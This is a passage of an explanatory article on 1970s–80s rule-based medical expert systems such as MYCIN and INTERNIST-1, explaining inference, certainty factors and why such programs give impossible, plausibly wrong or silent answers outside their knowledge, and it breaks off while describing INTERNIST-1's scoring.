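# Rule-based medical expert systems that answer when there is no answer

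## How does a rule-based medical expert system reach a conclusion?

A rule-based medical expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice about a patient by applying if-then rules that its builders took from medical specialists. University groups built the best-known examples in the 1970s and 1980s, and hospitals still run simpler related systems, mostly to produce alerts and standard comments. Such a program can do well within the narrow field its rules cover, but it may keep producing answers outside that field, including some that cannot be true of the patient. This happens mostly because of how the program ordinarily gets from a patient's data to a conclusion.

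Three systems come up throughout the literature. MYCIN, which a Stanford University group developed from the early 1970s, recommended antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood and later for meningitis. INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of general internal medicine and could diagnose several diseases in one patient. It is only loosely rule-based. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe over 500 disease profiles, each a list of findings with weights that doctors assigned by judgment, and a scoring procedure that ranks the diseases against each other. GARVAN-ES1, in Sydney, was much narrower and turned thyroid hormone results into a diagnostic comment for the laboratory report. It was also the only one of the three in long-term use. Gaines and Compton,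 in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, report that it had been in routine use since 1984, produced some 6,000 interpretations a year, and had about 650 rules for sixty diagnoses.

### The knowledge base and the inference engine

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules about the subject, and the inference engine applies them to the facts of a case. Almost all of MYCIN's medical knowledge was in the knowledge base, so the team could add or change a rule without rewriting the engine.

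Stanley Cohen, a clinical pharmacologist, and Stanton Axline, an infectious-disease physician, stated the rules in meetings. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, quickly had a prototype running that showed them the conclusions their rules led to. There were about 200 rules in 1975 and eventually about 500.

Compton and Jansen, drawing on the difficulty of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, argue that experts never report how they reach a decision. Instead, experts justify why the decision is correct, and the justification is accurate for the context in which they give it. Problems start when the justification is put into a knowledge base without that context. This is an interpretation of experience with one system, but it matters for how a rule-based system reaches a conclusion, because the engine can use only the written conditions.

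An engine can run rules in two directions. In forward chaining, it starts from the data. If A is true and the engine has the rule "if A, then B", it adds B. If it also has the rule "if B, then C", it then adds C.

*Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989), a listing whose vocabulary matches the published Garvan cases, provides an example. Suppose a laboratory reports a T3 (a thyroid hormone) of 3.5 and a free thyroxine index of 180, with no other thyroid test. One rule labels any T3 above 2.8 "high", and another does the same for an index above 155. A third rule turns the high index into an intermediate fact, roughly "thyroid hormone raised". A final rule prints a comment that the results are consistent with thyrotoxicosis (an excess of thyroid hormone) if T3 is high, thyroid hormone is marked as raised, there is no result for TSH (the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid), the results do not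 show raised binding protein, and the patient does not appear to be taking thyroxine.

Some rules in the same listing search the doctor's request note for strings of letters. If the note contains "preg", a rule sets the fact "pregnant" to true.

Backward chaining starts from a goal, say "find out about C". The engine looks for rules that conclude C and works back through their conditions until it reaches something that it can look up or that the user can answer. MYCIN worked mainly this way.

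### One MYCIN rule in one consultation

Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, print both a sample rule and a sample consultation. In plain English the rule runs like this:

> If the infection is a primary bacteremia (bacteria in the blood with no known source elsewhere in the body), the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

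The patient in the consultation is Fred Smith, a 55-year-old man. The printed dialogue shows questions and results but not the rules the system applied. Smith's details satisfy every condition of this rule, though, so the rule and the dialogue together illustrate the mechanism well enough.

The doctor enters a primary bacteremia that began on 5 May 1975 and a blood culture from 9 May. When the program prompts for the organism's identity, the doctor types "unknown". The identity is normally unknown at this point. A specimen may show some growth within 12 hours, but positive identification takes 24 to 48 hours or longer, and the doctor often has to decide on treatment before then.

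So the identity of the organism becomes a goal. The engine fetches a ready-made list of all rules whose conclusions bear on identity, and takes their conditions in turn. For the *Bacteroides* rule:

1. The infection has to be a primary bacteremia. The doctor has already entered this.
2. The culture has to come from a sterile site. Blood is on the stored list of such sites.
3. The organism has to have entered through the gut. If there is no value for this yet, finding one becomes a goal of its own. The engine looks for rules that could supply it, and if they do not settle the matter it prints a question. The doctor answers "GI", for gastrointestinal tract, and adds a 6 to mark that he is only moderately sure.

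All three conditions now hold, so the rule fires and the engine records *Bacteroides* as a possible identity, with some degree of certainty. If the doctor had been unable to answer the third question, the engine would have skipped the rule and continued with the others, as van Melle explains in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*.

MYCIN tried every rule relevant to a goal unless one of them settled it with certainty. In 1975 that meant up to about 30 rules for a single goal. Its designers considered this cautious, since a doctor would want to weigh all the evidence. For Fred Smith, the result is a list of six possible organisms, including *E. coli*, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and *Bacteroides fragilis*. After a few more questions about how ill he is, his allergies and his weight, the program recommends gentamicin to cover five of the six and clindamycin for *Bacteroides* alone. If the sample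 rule put *Bacteroides* on the list, that one rule added a second antibiotic to the prescription.

MYCIN also had a few forward-running rules. If the doctor entered an organism's identity with certainty, one of these rules filled in the organism's shape and staining properties, so the program did not have to work them out later.

### What a certainty factor expresses

The .7 in the rule is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how strongly the evidence supports or opposes a conclusion. A value of 1 means the conclusion is certainly true, -1 means it is certainly false, and a value near zero means the evidence does not clearly point either way. The experts who supplied each rule also estimated its certainty factor, and the engine combines these factors using fixed formulas as rules fire.

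A certainty factor is not a probability. In one exchange that van Melle reprints, a user asks whether an organism is a streptococcus, and the program lists the identities it has concluded, with *E. coli* at .74 and *Bacteroides* at .7. One organism cannot be both, so if these were probabilities they could not add up to 1.44. Certainty factors can, because each measures only the balance of evidence for one conclusion. Davis and colleagues deliberately let rival hypotheses stand side by side, and they kept the evidence for a hypothesis separate from the evidence against it before weighing the two.

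A high certainty factor means that the rules in the knowledge base strongly favour a conclusion, but those rules may not be the right ones for the patient.

### Only what the designers listed

The engine can only choose among conclusions it has been given. MYCIN limited the doctor's answers in the same way, storing the allowed values for each attribute and checking typed answers against them. GARVAN-ES1 could only reach the diagnoses its rules covered, and it had no specific comment for any other thyroid condition.

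Miller and colleagues state that INTERNIST-1 could not reach a diagnosis missing from its knowledge base. When they tried to test the program on 42 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969, they could use only 19, because in the other 23 at least one major diagnosis had no profile in the program. They estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, but the cases were complicated, and a patient with several major diagnoses is less likely to have all of them covered. If a patient has three, each with a 75 percent chance of being in the knowledge base, the chance that all three are there is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42 percent. The diagnoses they had to exclude were neither rarer nor more complex than the ones they kept.

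Leaving those cases out was fair enough for a test of the scoring method, since the program had no way to get them right. A doctor treating a patient cannot leave such cases out, because he does not know the final diagnosis yet.

### Explanations replay the rules

MYCIN's designers gave it an explanation facility so that it would not be a black box. A user who answered one of its questions with WHY was shown the rule that the engine was trying to apply. Typing WHY again showed the rule that had made the first one necessary, and so on up the chain. HOW worked in the other direction. It printed the rules that the program had successfully applied to establish a fact, along with their conclusions. Scott, Clancey, Davis and colleagues write in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that if the rules adequately show why the program took an action, printing them or their English translation is enough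 to explain it.

Assuming the sample rule fired for Fred Smith, HOW would have listed its three conditions about bacteremia, sterile site and gut. The facility could also explain why the program had not drawn some conclusions. In van Melle's example, a user asks why streptococcus was ruled out. The relevant rule requires a round organism, and the program had already recorded that this one was not round, so the engine never tried the rule.

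In both cases the explanation consists of rules that somebody wrote. If the *Bacteroides* rule needed a fourth condition that nobody thought of, the printout shows three conditions, all satisfied. This makes the facility good for a specialist checking whether a rule is sound, but much less useful for finding out whether the knowledge base covers the case at all.

### Where rules run today

The large diagnostic programs of the 1970s did not come into standard use, but if-then rules did. Alnattah, Jajroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, call rule-based clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians advice or alerts about a particular patient) one of the most mature and widely adopted uses of AI in clinical work. Their review found only 28 studies from 2007 to 2023, but it included only papers about software called a "rule engine",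 so the count doesn't show how common the technique is.

Drug alerts are probably the most familiar example. *Advancing drug-drug interactions research* describes rule-based systems as comparing the pairs of drugs on a prescription with a curated list of known interactions, typically without considering the patient's age or kidney function. Other rules combine the medication list with laboratory results and medical history. All these rules need constant upkeep, as *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* notes for prescribing alerts.

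Users may have little information about what such a system covers. In the survey *Implementation of medication alert systems and pharmacist satisfaction*, 35 of the 41 responding hospitals had a primary medication alert system, rule-based or not, but only 8 of those 35 had a manual that clearly specified the scope of the alerts.

Farquhar-Snow, Simone and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular practice*, give the example of a telephone-based system for monitoring heart failure outside the hospital. Its rules turn a patient's weight, blood pressure, heart rate and symptoms into alerts and instructions. They add that such systems are limited by their predefined rules and stored data, and that somebody has to add new knowledge by hand. Electrocardiographs have also long printed an automatic interpretation next to the trace. They traditionally do this by applying fixed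 criteria to the measured waves and intervals, although programs that learn from recordings now do some of this work.

RippleDown is a commercial product for producing laboratory comments, as GARVAN-ES1 once did. It shares its name with ripple-down rules, the method Compton and Jansen devised to keep rule collections like GARVAN-ES1's maintainable. According to Pacific Knowledge Systems' *Knowledge Builder User Guide Ver 8.2* (2021), the software comes with no clinical information or diagnostic function. Experts at each client site supply the criteria, so two laboratories with the same software can have quite different gaps in their criteria.

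## What does it mean to answer where no answer exists?

A gap in a laboratory's criteria is one of several reasons a rule-based system may have no correct answer for a patient. Sometimes a specialist could give the answer, but the program has no entry for it. At other times nobody can give it yet, or the question does not fit the patient. These cases call for different remedies. The same situation can also lead to different outputs, so the two are best considered separately.

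### Four situations without an answer

In the simplest case, the patient has a disease that is not in the knowledge base. This was true of more than half of the journal cases that INTERNIST-1's developers wanted to use as a test. A disease may also be missing because it is new. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the computer scientist John McCarthy mentions Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia that doctors came to understand only after the MYCIN team had finished its program. Treatments can be missing too, and a program cannot recommend a treatment it has no entry for.

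Sometimes the patient's disease is also in the knowledge base, but the findings do not show which of several diseases it is. The doctor cannot tell from them either, so a good answer is a list of candidates or advice to do another test. MYCIN's designers had this in mind from the start, and Fred Smith's doctor got such a list. The program fails if it instead picks one candidate and reports it as the diagnosis.

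A third possibility is that the record describes a patient who cannot exist. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006) imagine a transcriptionist who swaps a patient's weight and age, so the patient gets a dangerously wrong dose. In their banking example, a program approves a car loan for an 18-year-old who reported twenty years in the same job, when he may have meant two years or twenty months.

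If a clerk swaps the age and weight of a six-year-old who weighs 20 kilograms, the record shows a 20-year-old who weighs 6 kilograms, which is obviously wrong. But if the clerk does the same for a 60-year-old who weighs 65 kilograms, the record shows a 65-year-old who weighs 60 kilograms. That is plausible, so no check on that record alone would catch the mistake.

Finally, the question may not apply. A program that only chooses between diseases cannot answer correctly for a healthy patient, unless its builders included "no disease" among the conclusions. Likewise, a program that only chooses between drugs cannot answer correctly when no drug works against the patient's illness. Adding more diseases or drugs does not help, because the correct answer is not a disease or a drug.

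### Three kinds of output

An impossible answer is a conclusion that cannot be true of the patient, such as pregnancy in a man. A plausible wrong answer is a false conclusion that could easily have been true of the patient. A silent failure occurs when the system gives no conclusion or alert and the user takes this to mean that nothing is wrong.

Of these failures, the impossible answer is the most embarrassing but probably the least dangerous, because a reader can reject it without special knowledge. Plausible wrong answers and silent failures look just like the program's correct output.

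Any of the four situations can lead to any of these outputs. The entries in the table are made-up illustrations.

| Situation | Impossible answer | Plausible wrong answer | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease is not in the knowledge base | A man's tumour produces the hormone that pregnancy tests detect, and the program reports a pregnancy | The program reports a disease it does contain, with similar findings | No rule fires, and the report carries no comment |
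| The findings do not settle the question | The program reports as certain two diagnoses that exclude each other | The program reports one of several open possibilities as the diagnosis | No candidate scores high enough, and the program lists none |
| The recorded case cannot occur | A clerk enters a pregnant woman as male, and the program reports prostate disease | The program calculates a believable but wrong dose from swapped figures | A warning meant for children does not appear, because the child's weight of 20 is in the age field |
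| The question does not apply | The program diagnoses a human disease in a car | The program names a disease in a healthy patient | The program lists no drugs for an untreatable disease, and the doctor concludes that the patient needs no treatment |

An alert system is often right to show nothing, such as when a prescription is safe. But it also shows nothing when a prescription is dangerous and the rule for it is missing, so the screen looks the same in both cases.

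A better output in all four situations would be abstention, an explicit statement that the system has no reliable answer. MYCIN came close to this at one point in the consultation. According to McCarthy, if a doctor typed the name of a bacterium that was not on its list, the program replied "unrecognized response", refusing the entry without producing a false answer.

However, MYCIN rejected only the typed word. A doctor who typed "unknown", as Fred Smith's doctor did, still got candidates from among the organisms in its knowledge base. A doctor facing a new disease is more likely to type "unknown" than the name of the bacterium.

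### What "brittle" means

Brittleness is the usual word for the way these programs fail outside their field. By McCarthy's definition, brittle programs are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and they usually do not recognise their own limitations.

A program can have one of these defects without the other. MYCIN was hard to extend because somebody had to add each new organism and its rules by hand, but it did signal that it had reached a limit when it rejected the name of a new bacterium.

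Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quote McCarthy's definition of brittleness in *CYC*, an article about a project to give computers a large store of everyday knowledge. They themselves say that software shows brittleness when it meets problems its builders did not foresee.

Later writers on rule-based systems mostly keep the part about limits. In *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*, a paper by Richard Dazeley and Byeong-Ho Kang on detecting such failures traces brittleness to a system's failure to detect that its knowledge base is inadequate for an accurate and meaningful conclusion. They write that the system may perform exceptionally well within its field, but its competence quickly falls to "complete incompetence" as soon as a case needs knowledge from just outside that field.

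Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observe in *Expert Systems* that systems like MYCIN contain specialised knowledge for a single task, but that the written knowledge often does not include its own limits. MYCIN's *Bacteroides* rule, for example, does not specify the kinds of patient for whom the experts would not have vouched for it.

### The comparison with human experts

Human experts also become less competent outside their field, but supposedly more gradually. Dazeley and Kang attribute this to the many layers of general knowledge that people can fall back on.

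Lenat and colleagues describe how people draw on more and more general knowledge as their specific knowledge stops applying. People do this reluctantly, because general knowledge is less powerful. A cardiologist faced with an odd rash might go from cardiology to general medicine, and then to what any adult knows about rashes. Her answer would get vaguer at each step, and she would probably notice this.

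The textbook chapter *Expert/Knowledge-based Systems* lists competence that falls off gradually and knowledge of the limits of one's expertise as separate characteristics of human experts that designers should try to copy. Separating them seems right, since a system could get worse gradually and still give no sign of it.

None of these texts measures the slope in doctors, and some of the evidence on human experts suggests a rather steep one. The same chapter describes experiments in which chess players saw a board briefly and then reconstructed it from memory. Masters did far better than novices with meaningful positions, but there was little difference when the experimenters placed the pieces at random. Expert programmers likewise did no better than novices with scrambled programs.

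Human expertise can also disappear abruptly. A chess master shown a random board drops to the level of a novice, but even a novice can presumably see that the position makes no sense. A rule-based program has no such ordinary competence to fall back on beyond its special rules.

In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues instead compare the program with a trainee. They write that an expert system may outperform a trainee but lacks the trainee's insight that a problem may be beyond him. This is perhaps the more useful comparison, because a trainee who is not yet very good is safe to employ only because he asks for help.

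Compton and colleagues expect expert systems to be brittle inside their field as well as at its edge, making stupid errors even when they appear fairly complete. Findings can combine in so many ways that nobody asks the expert about every combination while building the system. Asking would not help much, because most of the combinations may never occur in practice and experts' replies become rather speculative when the data lie outside their experience.

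Dazeley and Kang draw the same idea as a bell curve, with the most frequently needed knowledge in the middle and rarely needed knowledge in tails that never quite end. In their diagram, the knowledge base covers very little of the tails and has gaps in the middle too. The diagram is conceptual and not based on data.

### Preece's formal terms

All the definitions so far depend on what a system fails to recognise, which is hard to check. *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece's survey of methods for testing such programs, gives definitions that refer only to inputs, rules and conclusions.

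He starts from a set of input data, which for a medical system is a patient's recorded findings. A set of data or conclusions is impermissible if the specialists declare that it represents a situation that cannot occur in the real world. Anything else is permissible. Two kinds of fault then have exact meanings:

- A knowledge base is *deficient* if there is at least one permissible case in which a conclusion that should follow does not follow.
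- A knowledge base is *ambivalent* if there is at least one permissible case from which the rules derive an impermissible set of conclusions.

Preece's example of deficiency uses abstract letters, but it can be put into medical terms. Suppose a system has two rules. If a scan shows a clot, it reports a clot. If the scan shows no clot and a blood marker is normal, it reports that there is no clot. Now a patient arrives with a scan that shows no clot and an abnormal marker. Neither rule applies, so the system reports nothing, although such a patient is possible and a doctor would want advice. Each rule may be sound on its own, and the fault shows only when someone works through the combinations of findings.

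Preece illustrates ambivalence with an imagined university. One rule classifies teaching assistants as staff, and another classifies enrolled teaching assistants as students. If the specialists have declared that nobody can be both, the rules are at fault because they classify an enrolled teaching assistant as both.

The example also shows how much depends on the declaration. At many universities people are both, and there the error would be in the declaration rather than the rules. Preece calls deficiency and ambivalence anomalies, meaning suspicious features that may be harmless or even intentional.

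Deficiency corresponds roughly to silent failure, and ambivalence to the impossible answer. In the case of the pregnant man, "male" is an input and "pregnant" is a conclusion, but the principle is the same. Preece describes EVA, a checking tool developed at Lockheed. Its basic version could detect only direct contradictions, such as "male" together with "not male". An extended version could find a potential pregnant man, but only if someone had already thought to state that "male" and "pregnant" are incompatible.

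The terms fit the other cases less well, and there is no specific term for a plausible wrong answer. If a program reports the wrong one of two possible diseases, every conclusion it has drawn is permissible. The knowledge base is deficient if the right disease is missing from the output, but it would be equally deficient if the program had reported nothing, even though a wrong diagnosis and no diagnosis may have very different outcomes for the patient.

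The definitions of deficiency and ambivalence also apply only to permissible cases, so a knowledge base could have neither problem and still calculate a dose for a 20-year-old who weighs 6 kilograms.

### How well documented are the standard examples?

The literature illustrates these failures with a few stories, which are useful for testing the distinctions but weak evidence of how real systems behaved.

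The best-known example is what Compton and colleagues call the "pregnant male syndrome". An expert system concludes from laboratory results that a patient is pregnant, and because it lacks the information that only females become pregnant, it draws the same conclusion about a man. Compton and colleagues introduce this as the classic example but signal doubt by adding "apocryphal?" in brackets, and they name no system, hospital or date. Dazeley and Kang call it a "famous apocryphal example", without the question mark, but they cite Compton and colleagues for it, so the two mentions count as one source.

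An impossible answer like this one reliably shows that something has gone wrong, but not whether the rules or the data are at fault. The man might have a hormone-producing tumour that the knowledge base does not contain. The laboratory might have mixed up two samples. Or a clerk might have entered the wrong sex, in which case the patient is a woman and the diagnosis is correct.

The cholera example is better documented because McCarthy names the program, MYCIN. If a user tells MYCIN that the patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy supposes that this would kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. Cholera kills through fluid loss, so the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid.

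McCarthy prints no transcript, so readers have to rely on his account of the exact output. That output fits what else is known of MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics and did not cover intestinal infections. He says a user could get the program to produce it, but does not claim that this happened with a real patient. He expects a physician to know that the diarrhoea needs treatment and to look elsewhere for how to treat it.

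In the table's terms, this is a plausible wrong answer to a case outside the knowledge base, though an unusual one. MYCIN had the organism on its list, since it would otherwise have rejected the name, and the antibiotic it recommended was reasonable. But it left out the rest of the treatment, including the most important item, and a reader who sees one sensible recommendation has little reason to suspect the omission.

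A third example comes from a lecture slide, *Interaction with Expert*. A 17-year-old girl had a persistent fever, headache, lethargy and heart symptoms. A program ranked lung cancer first, with a certainty of .81, and endocarditis (an infection of the inner lining of the heart), which was the correct diagnosis, second, with a certainty printed as "7" (presumably .7). A physician commented that lung cancer was consistent with the symptoms but that he would never expect it in a patient this young. The builders added rules to exclude certain cancers in young patients.

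The slide doesn't include a program name or a source for the patient, so this is best treated as a teaching example, though it may well come from a real project, given how oddly precise the numbers are.

This case also arguably had an answer. Endocarditis was in the knowledge base, the rules had found it, and the physician had no trouble choosing. The fault was that the lung cancer rules lacked an exception for age. Preece's definitions would probably not flag the case either, because lung cancer at 17 is extremely rare but not impossible, and specialists might hesitate to declare the combination impermissible.

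The last stock example is the rusty car with measles, usually attributed to Douglas Lenat, the founder of the CYC project. The attribution holds up, since Panton and colleagues, including Lenat, print the exchange in full and credit it to a 1990 book by Lenat and R. V. Guha. In the exchange, a user describes a 1969 Chevrolet to a skin-disease program as if it were a patient. In response to the program's questions, the user reports reddish-brown spots on the body, with no more on the trunk than elsewhere, and the program diagnoses measles.

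The joke works largely because cars and people both have a "body" and a "trunk", so the user can answer every question truthfully. The program has no rule that checks whether the patient is a living thing. But Panton and colleagues do not name the program, and the exchange reads like a thought experiment.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from the mid-1980s, Lenat tells a similar story about a real program, MYCIN. He says that if you ask it to help treat a broken bicycle, MYCIN will output the kind of meningitis the bicycle is most likely to have. He gives no record of anyone trying it, and the user would first have to enter a lot of clinical information about the bicycle. These stories fairly illustrate a question that does not apply, but they are less relevant to hospital practice than the cholera example, because a clinic's patients are human and the program's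 questions will usually make sense for them.

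## Why do the rules still produce an answer?

The pregnant man may be apocryphal, but it takes very little to build a program that would diagnose him. Three invented rules are enough:

- The pregnancy rule: if hCG is raised, conclude that the patient is pregnant.
- The referral rule: if the patient is pregnant, advise a referral for antenatal care.
- The anaemia rule: if haemoglobin is low and ferritin is low, conclude iron-deficiency anaemia.

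Pregnancy tests detect the hormone hCG, and the level of the protein ferritin reflects the body's iron stores. The engine works forwards from the laboratory results, and the program prints whatever the engine concludes.

### Three patients

A 29-year-old woman has a raised hCG and normal haemoglobin. She meets the pregnancy rule's condition, so the engine adds the fact "pregnant". That fact satisfies the referral rule, which adds the advice about antenatal care. The anaemia rule fails at its first condition. The program reports a pregnancy and a referral, and is very probably right.

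The engine does the same for a 29-year-old man with a raised hCG. His record contains the entry "male", but no rule has a condition about sex, so the engine never uses it. The program reports that he is pregnant and should have antenatal care.

Some testicular tumours produce hCG, so his result could be an early sign of a cancer that doctors can usually cure. The report does not mention this. A reader will immediately reject pregnancy as the explanation, but may then blame a mixed-up sample and forget about the result.

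The third patient has raised blood calcium but normal hCG, haemoglobin and ferritin. No rule mentions calcium, so no rule fires and the program prints nothing. An overactive parathyroid gland or cancer can raise calcium, so this blank report might also lead to a missed diagnosis.

The knowledge base lacks a rule for the patient with raised calcium. For the man, it lacks both an exception and a rule. If the builders add only the exception, so that the pregnancy rule reads "if hCG is raised and the patient is female", the program no longer reports that he is pregnant. But no other rule covers him, so he now gets a blank report too. This silent failure is arguably worse than an impossible answer. The builders also need a rule that recommends looking for a tumour when a man's hCG is raised. If they add only that rule, the program reports both a possible tumour and a pregnancy.

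The engine adds a conclusion only when a rule fires, so a missing rule alone produces no conclusion here. A false conclusion requires a rule that fires for a patient for whom it is wrong. In the man's case, that was the pregnancy rule, which is a good rule for the patients its author presumably had in mind.

The effect of a repair is easy to see with only three rules, but much harder to see in a large system. Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, a commentary on the MYCIN work, calls it a myth that rules are separate packets of knowledge. Each rule's role depends critically on which other rules are present, and how certainty passes between rules depends on the numbers in the other rules.

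### How "not known" becomes "no"

A missing rule can also lead to a false answer if another rule treats the absence of a conclusion as a fact. Suppose the radiology department asks for a fourth rule that prints "no pregnancy precautions needed for this scan" if the patient is not pregnant.

The engine now needs to establish "not pregnant", but no rule leads to that conclusion. The usual shortcut is to try to establish that the patient is pregnant and, if that fails, to treat "not pregnant" as true. Programmers call this negation as failure. It relies on the closed-world assumption that anything not stated or derivable is false.

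The assumption works well for a railway timetable because the railway lists every train, so if the timetable shows no train at 3 a.m., there is none. It is unreliable for patients because nobody lists everything that is true of a patient.

If a 29-year-old woman has not had her hCG measured, the pregnancy rule cannot fire, so the engine takes "not pregnant" as true and the program prints that the scan needs no precautions. It prints the same sentence for a woman with a normal hCG result. If the untested woman is pregnant, this answer is false and dangerous, even though the pregnancy rule itself is sound.

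A default conclusion has a similar effect. Builders who dislike blank reports might add the rule "if there is no other conclusion, print 'no abnormality detected'", and the patient with the raised calcium then gets an explicit all-clear.

Rules that look equivalent can behave differently when data is missing, depending on how an exception is worded. If a clerk has left the patient's sex blank, a rule that begins "if hCG is raised and the patient is female" does not fire, but under negation as failure, one that begins "if hCG is raised, unless the patient is male" does.

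Preece describes how KB-Reducer, a checking tool that Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Labs in 1987, handles such defaults. If a rule has a condition such as "not r", and no rule ever concludes "not r", the tool works out which missing findings would make it true. Preece's example has four rules:

- If a or b, then p.
- If c, then q.
- If p and q, then r.
- If d and not r, then not p.

Suppose a patient has a and d, and nobody has tested for c. From a, the rules conclude p. Because c is not in the record, it counts as false, so neither q nor r follows. That makes "not r" true by default, and together with d it gives "not p". The rules have concluded both p and its opposite. A positive test for c would have removed the contradiction.

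MYCIN handled this more carefully than many simpler systems, since it skipped a rule when the doctor answered "unknown" and this left the rule's conditions undecided. Early versions also allowed a rule to have an "else" part. According to Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, the engine used the "else" part only if the conditions were known to be false.

However, rule writers could introduce the closed-world assumption through the conditions they chose. MYCIN had several tests for whether a value, such as *E. coli* for an organism's identity, was true of the patient. The table follows Shortliffe's definitions.

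| Test | Holds if the certainty factor is | Result with no evidence (factor 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Same | above .2 | Fails |
| Not same | .2 or below | Holds |
| Thought not | below -.2 | Fails |
| Might be | -.2 or above | Holds |

"Thought not" requires evidence against *E. coli*. "Not same" also holds if there is no evidence, so it amounts to negation as failure. Both would probably sound like "it is not *E. coli*" to a specialist dictating a rule. A factor of 0 doesn't separate the cases either, since it can mean that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against is equal.

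### Weak evidence that adds up

In the toy knowledge base, a rule either fires or does not. Most of MYCIN's rules fired with some degree of certainty, which gives a knowledge base another way to reach a conclusion it should not reach.

When a MYCIN rule fired, the engine multiplied the lowest certainty factor among the rule's conditions by the rule's own certainty factor. In Shortliffe's example, the conditions are that an organism has a negative Gram stain (a standard staining test), is rod-shaped, and needs oxygen. Their certainty factors are 1, .8 and .6. The rule's own factor is .8, so its conclusion gets .6 × .8 = .48.

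If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combines them like this:

> combined factor = x + y(1 − x)

A factor of x is 1 − x short of complete certainty, and the other rule adds a fraction y of that difference. The combined factor can therefore approach 1 but not exceed it, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

Suppose three invented rules conclude that a patient has a blood infection: one from fever, one from a fast pulse and one from sweating. Each has a factor of .4, which MYCIN's printouts describe as "weakly suggestive evidence". For a patient with all three findings, the factor grows as follows:

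1. Fever alone gives 0.4.
2. The fast pulse raises this to 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64.
3. Sweating raises it to 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.784.

A fourth rule of the same strength would bring it to 0.87. At 0.8 and above, MYCIN's English translation of a rule changes to "strongly suggestive evidence".

This would be reasonable if the three findings were independent. But a fever tends to make the heart beat faster and the patient sweat, so they are largely the same finding counted three times. The factor should have stayed at 0.4 if the pulse and sweating add nothing to the fever, or landed between 0.4 and the formula's result if they add a little. The formula can also give too low a factor when two findings rarely occur together except in one disease. The engine handles all these cases the same way because the formula uses only the factors.

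MYCIN's rule format made double counting more likely. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter by members of the project, the team encouraged rule writers to split a statement of the form "if A or B or C, then D" into three rules. If all three fired for one patient, each added its own evidence, and the total could be very different from what the expert would have given for the single statement. If a specialist meant "any of these signs suggests infection, .4", the program could reach .784 from all three signs.

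The same chapter shows that the combined factor rapidly approaches 1 as rules are added, however weak each rule is. Ten rules with factors of 0.4 give 0.994, and even ten with factors of 0.1 give 0.65. According to the chapter, this never became a serious problem in MYCIN's field, but the formula would need changing for some other fields.

Strong evidence on the other side does not always help. At first MYCIN added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and then subtracted one from the other. With eight or nine supporting rules the total in favour might be .999, and a single opposing rule of -.8 would bring it down to .199. That was just below the level at which the program took a conclusion seriously, so one objection could cancel any number of supporting rules. In about 1977 Bill van Melle changed the formula for factors of opposite sign:

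> combined factor = (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|)

With .999 and -.8, this gives about .99, so the objection now has almost no effect. It would still have outweighed the three weak rules for infection, since .784 and -.8 combine to about -.07.

The old formula had occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions, and the change corrected that fault. But in an unusual patient, such as the 17-year-old with suspected lung cancer, a single objection may be what should outweigh the other evidence. An expert might give a rule about her age a factor of -.8 or -.9. If enough ordinary symptoms point to lung cancer, such a rule will not remove it from the top of the list. A factor of -1 would, but experts can rarely be that certain.

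Adams showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that MYCIN's method of combining evidence that all points the same way is almost the same as using probability theory and assuming that the findings are independent. MYCIN's developers had presented the method as an alternative to probability theory, so they had made this assumption without stating its consequences.

Experts therefore cannot choose the numbers freely. Suppose 1 in 11 patients has a disease, and a finding supports it with a strength of .7. By Adams's equations, this finding multiplies the probability by 8, to 8 in 11. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, another independent finding can multiply it by at most 11/8, which corresponds to a strength of less than .04. Starting again from 1 in 11, two independent findings of strength .4 would each multiply the probability by 5, giving an impossible 25 in 11.

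Adams assumes here that the findings are independent both among all patients and among those with the disease. He notes that most people in the field assume independence only within each disease group, in which case the limit does not apply. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN’s Certainty Factors* makes the more basic objection that the original definition of certainty factors is inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them.

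MYCIN still performed well in its own field. Adams thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. That explanation gives little reason to trust MYCIN with patients outside the field, because nobody had tested the numbers on them.

### Something always comes first

A program that ranks diseases can put the wrong one first even when all its rules work correctly. It ranks some disease first for every patient, including patients whose disease is not among those it can rank.

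For each disease, INTERNIST-1 added points for the patient's findings that suggested it. It subtracted points for findings that the disease usually causes but the patient did not have, and for findings the patient had that the disease did not explain. It then compared the leading disease with its competitors and settled on a diagnosis only if the lead was large enough.

The penalty for an unexplained finding depended on the finding's general importance, not on which disease the program was scoring. If no listed disease explained a finding, every disease therefore lost the same number of points. These equal penalties cancelled out when the program compared scores, though they could otherwise have served as a warning.

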